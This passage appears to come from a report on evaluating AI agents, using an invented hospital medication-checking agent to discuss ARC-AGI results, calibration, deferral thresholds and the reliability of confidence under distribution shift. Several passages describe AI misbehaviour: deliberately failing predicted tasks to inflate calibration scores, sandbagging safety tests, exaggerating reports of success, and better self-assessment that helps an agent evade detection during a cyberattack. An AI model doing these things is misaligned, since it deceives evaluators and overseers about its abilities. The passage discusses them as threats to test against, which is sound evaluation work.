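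The foundation's evidence for this includes a transcript from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's files represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly matched green to 3 and magenta to 6 although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. The transcript strongly suggests that the training data contained ARC tasks, but it doesn't show how much they raised the score. Other improvements came from changes to the harness, the instructions and code around a model. In December 2025 the company Poetiq reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks by adjusting the harness for GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

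The scores alone do not show how much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from a general ability to adapt and how much from training on similar games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one, but the semi-private games are harder by design, so the gap does not show how much training on similar games helped. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra impressive for building symbolic models of the games, and says the key unknown is how robust that ability is. Testing a model on games that were written after its release and are unlike the existing ones would give better evidence.

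The hospital can measure wear directly if it plans for it. Suppose it has 40 novelty classes of the kind described earlier. It draws 20 at random to discuss with the supplier and keeps the other 20 in reserve. After the supplier has improved the agent, the agent passes 19 of the discussed classes and 14 of the reserved ones. Because the split was random, only luck could have made the reserved classes harder. If the supplier's work had helped equally with both groups, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 4.6% of the time:

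[C(20,6) × C(20,1) + C(20,7)] ÷ C(40,7) ≈ 0.046

C(20,6) is the number of ways to choose 6 classes from 20. The agent failed seven classes in all, and the formula gives the chance that six or seven of them would fall in the reserved group.

The hospital's best estimate of the agent's success rate on further classes from its list is therefore 14 out of 20, or 70%. Averaging all 40 results would give 82.5%, which is too high. Once the supplier starts working on a reserved class, the hospital needs to replace it with a new one. The old class can still show whether a later version of the agent has lost an ability.

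The foundation replaces whole tests in a similar way. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require people or machines to come up with new ideas.

### From games to other work

A fresh test of adaptation measures adaptation to a particular kind of task. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the games with its adapter, but it failed to solve three of First Proof's ten research problems, and reviewers judged that only four of its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Research mathematics is much harder for people than the games are, so these results do not mean that Astra adapts badly, but nobody could have predicted them from its score on the games.

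Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and to do best where answers can be checked reliably. In the games, a move uses almost no resources, its result appears at once, and people have already shown that a solution exists. In open-ended work such as research, an experiment can be expensive and its result ambiguous, and a promising idea may lead nowhere.

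An agent can't raise its score on ARC-AGI-3 by exaggerating its success, because software counts its actions. But an exaggerated report could mislead a hospital that asked its agent whether it had adjusted to the new units and accepted the answer. The hospital should instead judge the agent by its decisions on orders after the change.

Checking medication orders is partly like the games, since the agent can often look up what it needs in a database. But the games let a player learn by making mistakes, and an undo button reverses many of them. A hospital agent that approved an order to learn a dosing rule would be experimenting on a patient. Every game also has a solution, so a perfect score is no evidence that an agent will stop when it should.

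The hospital could check whether game scores are useful for its purposes by testing several models on its own novelty classes. If the two tests were unrelated, five models would come out in the same order on both only 1 time in 120. A match would therefore make it reasonable for the hospital to use game scores to shortlist models. The hospital still could not use the scores to support an error rate of 1 in 1,000, because even a perfect ranking does not show how often the best model is wrong.

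### Whether adapting weakens earlier evidence

When the agent learns to convert a ward's weights from pounds, it is no longer quite the system the hospital tested. Under Littlewood's strict rule for repaired software, the hospital would have to restart its count of correct orders from zero each time the agent learned something like this.

How much of the earlier evidence still applies after the agent adapts depends on what the hospital tested. An error rate below 1 in 1,000 describes how the agent behaved at the time of the test. Novelty trials measure how it reacts to a change, so their results can still hold after it has adapted to one. But those trials began with an empty memory and lasted a few dozen orders, while after six months of real work the agent may have notes from 360,000. The hospital can narrow this gap by saving copies of the agent's memory from different wards and dates,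 and starting some of its trials from them.

An agent can also apply a lesson where it doesn't hold. Suppose the agent learns to divide weights by 2.2 on a ward that has switched to pounds, and then does the same on a ward that still uses kilograms. It will treat a 66-kilogram patient as weighing 30 kilograms and approve less than half the proper dose. ARC-AGI-3 is unlikely to reveal this kind of mistake, because on the standard harness a model keeps its notes only within a single game. After each adaptation, the hospital therefore has to test the agent on ordinary orders from unaffected wards as well as orders from the ward that changed.

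Retesting the adapted agent need not take as long as the original test. The hospital can give it the same 3,000 orders that pharmacists have already marked, and compare its decisions with the old ones. Where the decision is the same, the old mark still applies. If 60 decisions differ, pharmacists have to mark only those, which takes three hours instead of 150.

The shortcut works only if the agent has not learned from those 3,000 orders, so the hospital must keep them out of the agent's notes and feedback. The hospital must also check that the recorded answers are still correct, since a dosing rule may have changed. It needs new orders from the ward that uses pounds, because the old ones don't cover that situation. If the agent handles 300 of these new orders without an error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate there is below 1 in 100. That is a much weaker claim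 than the one the hospital makes for the agent's ordinary work.

The hospital could also stop the agent from changing its own long-term notes. The agent would propose each new note, and a pharmacist would approve a batch once a week after running these checks. Between batches, the hospital would know which set of notes its evidence covered. However, the agent would adapt more slowly. If a ward switched to pounds the day after a batch was approved, the agent would have to pass every weight-based order there to a pharmacist for nearly a week.

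## Measuring whether the system can tell what it can and cannot do

An agent that never defers can pass most tests of adaptation, so testers need a separate way to check whether the invented hospital agent recognises the orders it would get wrong. For each order, a tester compares the agent's estimate of its chance of success with whether it succeeds. When the agent defers, it makes no decision to check. The tester therefore runs each order twice in separate conversations, once with deferral allowed and once with instructions to approve or reject the order regardless. Nobody acts on the forced decisions, so the wrong ones do no harm.

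### Ways to obtain an estimate

The simplest method is to ask the system how likely it is to succeed at a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave language models a programming problem, told them not to solve it yet, and asked for the percentage chance that they would get it right in one attempt. To encourage careful estimates, the researchers warned the models that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake".

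A system's stated chance of success may contain no information about the task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small, untrained agent that put its chance of success at exactly 0.50 at the start of each of 64 tasks. This number cannot help anyone decide which tasks to hand over, and neither can the placeholder of 0.5 that the Nao robot used for movements it had never tried.

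A tester can also infer a model's confidence from its choices. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses a "Delegate Game", in which a model can either answer a question or hand it over. The researchers know from an earlier test which questions the model tends to get wrong, so they can check whether it hands those over more often. The hospital agent's deferrals are choices of this kind. They show what the agent will do, but they depend on both its confidence and its willingness to take risks.

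A third method is to give the agent the same order ten times and count how often it reaches the same decision. For answers in ordinary language, software first has to group the ones that mean the same thing. Disagreement suggests that the agent is guessing. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this method can miss errors that a model makes consistently. If the agent reads a weight of 44 pounds as kilograms all ten times, its decisions will all match and all be wrong. The repeats also make each order about ten times as expensive to process.

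A probe is a small program trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model will succeed. Its developers record that activity on thousands of questions, grade the answers, and train the program to detect which patterns go with wrong ones. *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) notes that probes, and further training of the model itself, generally give better estimates than asking the model, though what such training teaches a model is a separate question. The hospital could not build a probe for a commercial model whose internal activity it cannot see.

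Robots and other systems that plan with an explicit model of their surroundings can simulate a plan to estimate its chance of success. Suppose a delivery robot in the same invented hospital simulates a trip to the pharmacy 1,000 times, with random variation in crowds and lift delays. It arrives on time in 930 runs, so it estimates a 93% chance of arriving on time. If its map omits a door that staff lock at night, every simulated trip will pass through the doorway as if it were open, and the estimate will be far too high at night.

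These methods produce different kinds of numbers. When nine out of ten repeated decisions agree, the hospital has to estimate the chance of success from how often the agent was right in past tests with the same level of agreement. That rate may not be 90%.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to defer because it is the same for right and wrong answers. A tester therefore also has to measure discrimination, which is how well the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

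Suppose the hospital assembles 1,000 deliberately hard orders. When forced to decide them all, the agent gets 100 wrong. Its stated confidence falls into three groups:

| Stated chance of success | Orders | Right | Wrong | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |
| 95% | 350 | 325 | 25 | 93% |
| 50% | 150 | 80 | 70 | 53% |

The usual measure of calibration takes the gap between stated confidence and actual success rate in each group, ignores whether it is positive or negative, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

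calibration error = Σ (share of orders in the group × |actual success rate − stated confidence|)

The result here is about 1.25 percentage points, which is small. To measure discrimination, the tester pairs every right decision with every wrong one, which makes 900 × 100 = 90,000 pairs. The right decision has the higher confidence in 69,775 pairs, and the two confidences are equal in 16,200. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.87.

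Suppose a second and a third agent make the same decisions as the first. The second always states 90%, so its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The third states 100%, 99% and 98% where the first stated 99%, 95% and 50%. Its AUROC is still 0.87 because the order of the groups has not changed, but its calibration error is more than 9 percentage points.

The overconfident agent is the better of these two because the hospital can correct its stated confidence without changing the agent itself. Once the hospital has seen that the agent is right on only 53% of the orders it marks 98%, it can defer all orders with that mark. Relabelling can't separate the orders of the agent that always states 90%, because they all have the same label. The correction depends on the agent still being right on 53% of the orders it marks 98% when the orders change.

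*AwarenessBench* scores calibration by sorting confidence into ten equal bands and subtracting the calibration error from 1. These bands are too coarse for the hospital because 91% and 99.9% fall into the same one, and the agent may approve an order only at 99.9%. To check whether "99.9%" is accurate, the hospital needs thousands of orders that were given that confidence.

### What deferring achieves

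If the agent defers the 150 orders in its lowest group, it passes on 70 of the 100 that it would have got wrong. It takes on the other 850 and gets 30 of them wrong:

coverage = 850 ÷ 1,000 = 85%

selective risk = 30 ÷ 850 ≈ 3.5%

needless deferrals = 150 − 70 = 80

If the agent had deferred 150 orders at random, they would have included about 15 of the errors, and the selective risk would have stayed at 10%. If it could perfectly tell good orders from bad, it would have deferred exactly the 100 bad ones, for a coverage of 90% and no errors. The hospital can also move the cut-off so that the agent defers the middle group too, which lowers coverage to 50% and selective risk to 1%. A supplier who reports results for only one cut-off may have picked the most flattering, so the hospital should ask for results across the whole range.

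These figures are imprecise. Thirty errors in 850 orders are consistent with a true selective risk of about 2.4% to 5%, and catching 70 of 100 errors is consistent with a true catch rate of about 60% to 79%.

They also describe only hard orders. Suppose that in ordinary work the agent would get 2 of its 2,000 daily orders wrong. If it deferred the same shares of its errors and of the orders it could handle as it did on the hard orders, it would catch 1.4 errors a day and needlessly defer about 178 orders, which would take pharmacists nearly nine hours. Those needless deferrals would be almost 9% of orders, above the 5% limit in the hospital's claim. The true number is probably lower, because ordinary orders are easier and should raise fewer doubts, but the hospital has to measure it on ordinary orders.

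### When to act

Let p be the chance of success, b the gain from succeeding and c the loss from failing, both compared with deferring. Acting is worthwhile if its expected value is above zero:

pb − (1 − p)c > 0

Rearranging gives the rule that the system should act only if

p > c ÷ (b + c)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the system should act whenever it is more likely than not to succeed. In the hospital, a correct decision saves one pharmacist check, so b is 1. A wrong approval is as bad as 1,000 checks but also saves one, so c is 999 and the threshold is 99.9%, as in the hospital's claim. A wrong rejection is as bad as 20 checks but also saves one, so c is 19 and the threshold is 95%. The agent should therefore need less confidence to reject an order than to approve one.

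The same weights show whether the agent's deferrals are worth having. This table gives the total cost of the 1,000 hard orders, measured in pharmacist checks, on the assumption that pharmacists make no mistakes:

| Policy | If every error is a wrong approval | If every error is a wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Defer the 150 orders marked 50% | 30,150 | 750 |
| Defer everything below 99% | 5,500 | 600 |
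| Defer all 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the errors are wrong approvals, the hospital should send every order of this kind to a pharmacist, even though the agent catches most of its mistakes. If they are wrong rejections, the agent saves work, but the hospital should send the middle group to a pharmacist as well, because the agent is right on only 93% of those orders and a rejection requires 95%. An agent that used its own estimate of 95% would not defer them. A calibration error of two points is therefore enough to cause the wrong decision when the agent's accuracy is close to the threshold.

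### How well language models predict their success

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest models tested. In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately tried to solve them. The researchers turned off the models' private reasoning because a model could have used it to solve a task before giving its estimate.

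Every model expected to solve more tasks than it did. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but more capable models were not generally better at this. The Claude models became less overconfident and better at making this distinction from one generation to the next, but most of them were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

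The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model was offered nine contracts in sequence, each for one programming task. It could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 for a correct solution or lose $1 for a wrong one. It saw the result before the next offer. The tasks came from a pool of 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. The experiment covered all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all contracts were solvable. A model that accepted or declined everything would therefore make nothing on average, while one that accepted only the solvable tasks would average 50 cents per contract.

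Some models, including GPT-4.1, hardly changed their behaviour, although the instructions told them to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those it was offered, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but their discrimination had improved only slightly. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

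A model's profits can rise because it becomes less overconfident, even if it gets no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose it gives every solvable task a 90% chance of success and every unsolvable one 80%. It separates them perfectly, but both estimates are above the 50% threshold, so it accepts everything and earns nothing. If failure leads it to lower both estimates by 35 points, to 55% and 45%, it accepts only the solvable tasks and earns the maximum.

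Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions were consistent with their stated probabilities. For nearly all contracts, each model accepted those with a stated probability above a threshold, which could depend on its profits so far. The thresholds showed that the models were risk-averse. For example, a model that accepts a $1 bet only above 60% gives a lost dollar 1.5 times the weight of a gained one. The decisions were therefore roughly rational given the models' estimates, which were too high. For a verifier, this is encouraging evidence that a stated probability can predict what a model will do, at least when the model gives the probability and the decision in the same reply.

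The contracts were an easy test of discrimination in one respect, because they left out every task that some models could solve and others couldn't. Difficult decisions in a hospital are more likely to involve such borderline cases.

The third experiment tested ten models on 499 software repairs, each allowing up to 70 actions, such as running a command. The models estimated their chance of success after every action and again after submitting their work. As they worked, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less so. Discrimination was significantly better at the end than at the start for only four of the ten models, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

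The Sonnet models' discrimination rose at first and then fell, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to complete and then slowly rose on the tasks they were failing too. Several recovered some discrimination when asked to reflect on the finished work. If the hospital agent behaves like this, a doubt it expresses early in a long order may be more reliable than its later confidence, so the hospital should record both.

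A tester should compare an agent's mid-task estimates of its chance of success with a simpler predictor, such as the number of steps taken so far. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* did this for small agents performing simulated household chores. Among repeated attempts at the same chore, the agents' stated confidence separated success from failure with an AUROC of about 0.65. The step count alone scored at least 0.68, presumably because longer attempts tend to fail. Without that comparison, a tester might credit the agents with some insight into their own performance.

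Better self-assessment could make some systems more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack is harder to catch if it can avoid steps that would fail. A model that tries to score low on a safety test also needs to know which questions it could have answered.

### Evidence from 2026

A later paper, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), found that agents were also overconfident when judging work they had just completed. The largest gap between estimated and actual success was for a Gemini agent that put its success rate at 77% when it was 22%. Asking the agents to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, tended to give the best calibration but did not remove the overconfidence. The hospital could similarly ask its agent to look for a reason why an approval might be wrong before it states a probability.

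*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. Recent models underestimated their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 placed themselves at about the same level, though Fable 5.2 is much stronger. The models barely changed their estimates when they could search the web and run programs to test themselves. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must be more recent models. Variengien describes these as quick experimental results.

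Both findings can be true because one concerns a model's general ability and the other its chances on particular tasks. To place itself on a general scale, a model needs information about what kind of model it is, which Variengien suggests comes largely from what people wrote about earlier, weaker models. To predict its success on one task, a model can use the task itself, which may seem easier than it is. The hospital agent might underestimate its general ability, estimating that systems like it get about 80% of hard orders right when it gets 90% right. It might still overestimate its chances on particular orders, giving its individual decisions an average confidence of 97%.

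The models also differ, and those in Barkan and colleagues' experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their overconfidence may not carry over fully to newer models. The hospital can't correct for either bias by adding or subtracting a standard amount. It has to collect estimates from the model it will use, about the orders that model will check. It can ignore the agent's estimate of its general ability, because no decision about an order depends on that estimate.

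### Factual questions and questions without answers

Factual questions are a simple way to test whether models decline questions they cannot answer correctly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, collected 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm where they work, has since removed questions that had become too easy. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts a point and declining leaves the score unchanged, and the net score ranges from −100 to 100.

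The test also produces a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered partially. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59%. This means that when the model does not produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one 59% of the time. The figure is easily misread as the share of all its answers that are false. GPT-6.2 Astra still guesses despite its wide knowledge, since only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly.

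The scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* predate both of those models. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46. The remaining figures follow from these by arithmetic:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
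| Declined or partly answered | about 37% | about 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | about 7% | about 24% |

The last row is the selective risk. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but someone who relies on its answers will be misled about three times as often. Developers can evidently change this behaviour. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the lowest hallucination rate among the leading models was 28%, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more than three times as high. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is now 4%. The questions have changed since, but probably not enough to explain such a large drop.

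*AwarenessBench* also compares models with 36 people. The lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 50.6% on the self-awareness part of the test, which includes predicting one's own success. That gap overstates the difference in knowing one's limits, because this part also includes recognising one's own writing, for which *AwarenessBench* sets people's score at 100%. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025.

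The questions in all these tests have answers, which the model may or may not know. *AbstentionBench*, which researchers at Meta published in 2025, covers questions that nobody could answer as asked, for example because they omit a necessary detail or rest on a false premise. It found that training models to reason at length made them worse at declining such questions. For the hospital, the equivalent is an order that doesn't state the route of administration, so the drug could be given as an injection or a tablet. The hospital should test each such order alongside a copy that states the route. If the agent defers both, it is reacting to something other than the missing route, and if it approves both, it has not noticed the omission.

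### Why tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary grading encourages models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 1,000 questions where each guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model that always guesses gains about 100 points and makes about 900 false statements, while a model that always admits ignorance scores zero. Developers who select models by test scores will choose the one that guesses.

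Many of the best-known benchmarks give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a test of software repair, among them. It adds that people who rate answers during a model's training often prefer confident ones, which also discourages the model from expressing uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence target, t, in its instructions, and subtract enough for a wrong answer that guessing pays only above the target. The rule for acting gives the size of the penalty. With a gain of 1 for a right answer, the threshold is c ÷ (1 + c), and setting this equal to t gives:

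c = t ÷ (1 − t)

A target of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% requires a penalty of 9. For a target of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3, but the paper gives 2, which corresponds to a target of 67%.

The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon 68 to 59 on the factual questions. With a penalty of 1, it loses 46 to 54. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would score −130 for Claude Fable 5.1 and about 18 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 might have declined more questions if the instructions had mentioned such a penalty, so the instructions have to state the target. Otherwise, the test partly measures how well a model guesses what the examiner wants.

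Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt these targets, because a few special tests of hallucination do little if most tests still reward guessing. The hospital can run the same orders with targets of 90%, 95% and 99.9%. As the target rises, the agent should defer more and its selective risk should fall. If it defers the same orders each time, it is ignoring the target. If it defers more but its selective risk stays the same, it is choosing the extra deferrals no better than chance.

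### How a system can game each measure

A system can score well on any one of these measures without being able to recognise its limits. A supplier may cause this, even without intending to, by adjusting an agent until one number improves. When Chen and colleagues searched for better refusals, for example, the success rate on tasks that were possible fell by half.

| Measure | How to score well without recognising limits | What exposes the problem |
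|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | State the average success rate every time | Discrimination |
| Selective risk | Defer everything except the easiest cases | Coverage and needless deferrals |
| Coverage | Never defer | Selective risk |
| Hallucination rate | Decline almost every question | The share of questions answered correctly |
| Correct yes-or-no predictions of success | Always say "no" on a very hard test | Separate results for the tasks it can and can't do |

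The hallucination rate is especially easy to lower. An earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis put MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first with a rate of 1%. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have ranked higher, with a rate of zero. The knowledge-boundary score in *AwarenessBench* has a similar weakness, because it counts all correct predictions together. A model that solves 20% of the questions can score 80% by always predicting that it will fail.

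Discrimination is harder for a system to fake, but a tester can inflate it through the choice of cases. If the hospital adds 100 blank orders to its 1,000 hard ones, and the agent gives each blank order a 0% chance of success, the AUROC rises from 0.87 to 0.93, even though the agent is no better at recognising a subtle overdose. The hospital should therefore calculate discrimination separately for each kind of order, and leave out cases that a simple check for empty fields would catch.

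A net score that penalizes errors is more resistant, since deferring everything earns zero. With the hospital's penalty of 999, though, zero is hard to beat. An agent that decides 1,000 orders and gets two wrong scores 998 − 1,998 = −1,000. The hospital would be better off without that agent, so a score below zero is correct. But the limit on deferrals in the hospital's claim would still rule out an agent that defers everything.

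A system could make its calibration and discrimination both look excellent by predicting that it will get certain orders wrong and then failing them on purpose. Keeping the prediction and the attempt in separate conversations, as Barkan and colleagues did in their first experiment, makes this harder because the model cannot see what it predicted. The hospital can also compare the agent's success rate in the self-assessment test with its rate on the same orders when nobody asks for a prediction. A much lower rate in the test would mean that the test had changed the agent's performance as well as measuring its confidence.

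## Checking whether self-assessment holds in unfamiliar situations

The invented hospital agent's self-assessment matters most on orders unlike those in the test. The hospital can use test results to correct the agent's overconfidence, but only while new orders resemble the test orders. If a ward starts recording weights in pounds, the agent may make mistakes on orders it marks 100%, and a correction fitted to the old orders won't account for them.

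### How calibration fails when the cases change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured this effect in image classifiers. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, and compared several methods of improving a network's confidence. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a network's confidence by one factor, which the developer chooses using familiar images. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks (ten in this study) that the developer trains separately. On one collection of small photographs, the calibration errors in percentage points were:

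| Method | Median distortion | Worst quarter of distortions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 or more |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 or more |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 or more |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images, but on advertising data that the researchers had partly scrambled, it gave worse probabilities than no correction. Ensembles did best overall, though not well enough to rely on. When the task was to identify bacteria from their DNA, with unfamiliar kinds mixed in, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

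Language models have similar problems. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a model that was overconfident even on familiar questions. When it stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. On questions from Al Jazeera, an unfamiliar source, its stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.587, little better than chance. A probe of the model's internal activity was more reliable. On questions from Sky Sports, another unfamiliar source, the probe's calibration error was 6.4 points, compared with 17.8 for the stated confidence.

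Other probes have worked less well in new settings. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they work reasonably well on new sets of questions in the same field but inconsistently in a different field, such as when they move from factual questions to mathematics. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports the same inconsistency when probes move to unfamiliar code and factual questions. The forecasting probe may have kept working because only the source of the questions changed, not the task.

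A probe that predicts whether a model has judged its own work correctly can fail when the tasks change. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models write programs and then answer yes or no to whether each program was correct. The models misjudged many of their own programs, so the researchers trained probes to predict which answers were right. For gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained on programming puzzles had an AUROC of 0.83 on new puzzles but 0.48 on practical programming tasks (0.5 is chance). The model's own confidence in its answers was about equally predictive on both kinds of task, but only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57 on the puzzles and 0.60 on the practical tasks.

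Changing only the programming language lowered the probe's score less. For the other model, Qwen3-Coder, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The researchers also located the part of the model's internal activity that controls its verdict. They copied activity from the model's assessment of one program into its assessment of another and checked that the verdict changed. The score of a probe that read only this part fell less, from 0.76 to 0.73. However, this method had no clear advantage with gpt-oss-20b, and it did not make predictions reliable when the kind of task changed.

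### What models learn when they are trained to predict their accuracy

An experiment by Yax and colleagues helps explain why a trained estimate can be excellent on familiar questions and poor on others. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They kept whole topics out of the training and used them for the test. In medicine, for example, the models trained on topics including pharmacology and surgery, and the test covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

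Before training, the models' stated percentages barely correlated with their accuracy on the test topics, averaging 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the first comes from the models' written answers and the second from a probe, but the correlation improved for every model on every set of questions.

To find out what the models had learned, Yax and colleagues compared this trained confidence with two quantities. One was accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The other was output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on a single option, right or wrong:

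consistency = 1 − H ÷ log(number of options)

The entropy H measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across the options. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it always chooses the same one. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option gets the 97%, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and may be only 1% if it is wrong.

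Trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on questions further from it. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, and the training had included easy additions and harder multiplications. On this test, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On the medical test, whose topics were further from the training, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also switched to following consistency. Among individual questions, the less a question resembled the nearest training questions, the more closely the models' confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy.

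Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned two different things. Early in training, they learned to use consistency, which is available for any question because it is a property of a model's own internal state. Later, they learned to predict accuracy, but only for questions like those in the training set. This second ability resembles a record of which topics the model usually gets right, which an outside observer could also compile. When the researchers attached the probe halfway through the network instead of at the end, confidence still followed consistency, but most of its extra link with accuracy disappeared.

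On unfamiliar topics, a model that reliably gives the same wrong answer looks as confident and competent as one that reliably gives the right answer. On the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence greatly overestimated its accuracy on many of the questions it consistently got wrong. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, since it can learn a falsehood from its training data as firmly as a fact.

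If the hospital agent always reads pounds as kilograms, probing its internal activity is no more likely to expose the mistake than repeating the order. The hospital needs information from outside the agent, such as the patient's weight at an earlier visit. To measure how serious the problem is, testers can select the orders on which the agent makes the same decision ten times out of ten and check whether its confidence is lower when that decision is wrong. If it isn't, the agent's confidence can't help the hospital find its consistent mistakes.

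The experiment covers only small models, which answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Larger models that reason at length might do better. The training also left the models unable to answer the questions, so a developer using this method would have to run the estimator as a separate copy of the model.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If confidence becomes less reliable on unfamiliar orders, the hospital could try to detect those orders automatically and send them to a pharmacist. Most detectors calculate one of these scores:

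| Score | What it measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far the model's internal representation of an input lies from its representations of the training inputs | The model represents a new kind of thing in the same way as a familiar one |
| Uncertainty | How undecided the model is between the answers it knows | A familiar input is ambiguous, or the model is sure of a wrong answer about a new one |
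| Likelihood | How probable the input is according to a statistical model of familiar data | A new kind of input has perfectly ordinary values |

Li and colleagues demonstrate each weakness. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the classifier had never needed to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. In other experiments, uncertainty-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

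To decide whether an input is unfamiliar, a detector has to compare how probable it is under unfamiliar conditions with how probable it is under familiar ones. Likelihood provides only the second of these, although it seems the most direct measure. On the ward that uses pounds, a patient who weighs 45 kilograms appears in the record as 99. Since 99 kilograms is an ordinary weight, a model of familiar orders does not flag it. The software can check for pounds only if its designers have included that possibility.

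A detector trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs can still miss other kinds. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then put bottles and cans in that category, but not hamsters or mice. Training a network to be uncertain about unusual images also reduced its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on distorted images of familiar things, many of which it could otherwise have classified correctly. An agent that has learned to doubt everything unfamiliar may similarly adapt less well.

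Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not find the limits of a system's competence, because some unfamiliar inputs are not too hard for the system. BAE Systems' first software for DARPA's programme on competence could detect an environment a system had not been trained for, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. That is useful, but the user still would not know whether the system can handle the new environment.

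The hospital also doesn't know what data a commercial model was trained on, but it knows which orders it used in its own tests and can measure how far a new order lies from them. If the distance is large, the test results are weak evidence about that order, though the agent may still handle it correctly.

### What the impossibility results assume

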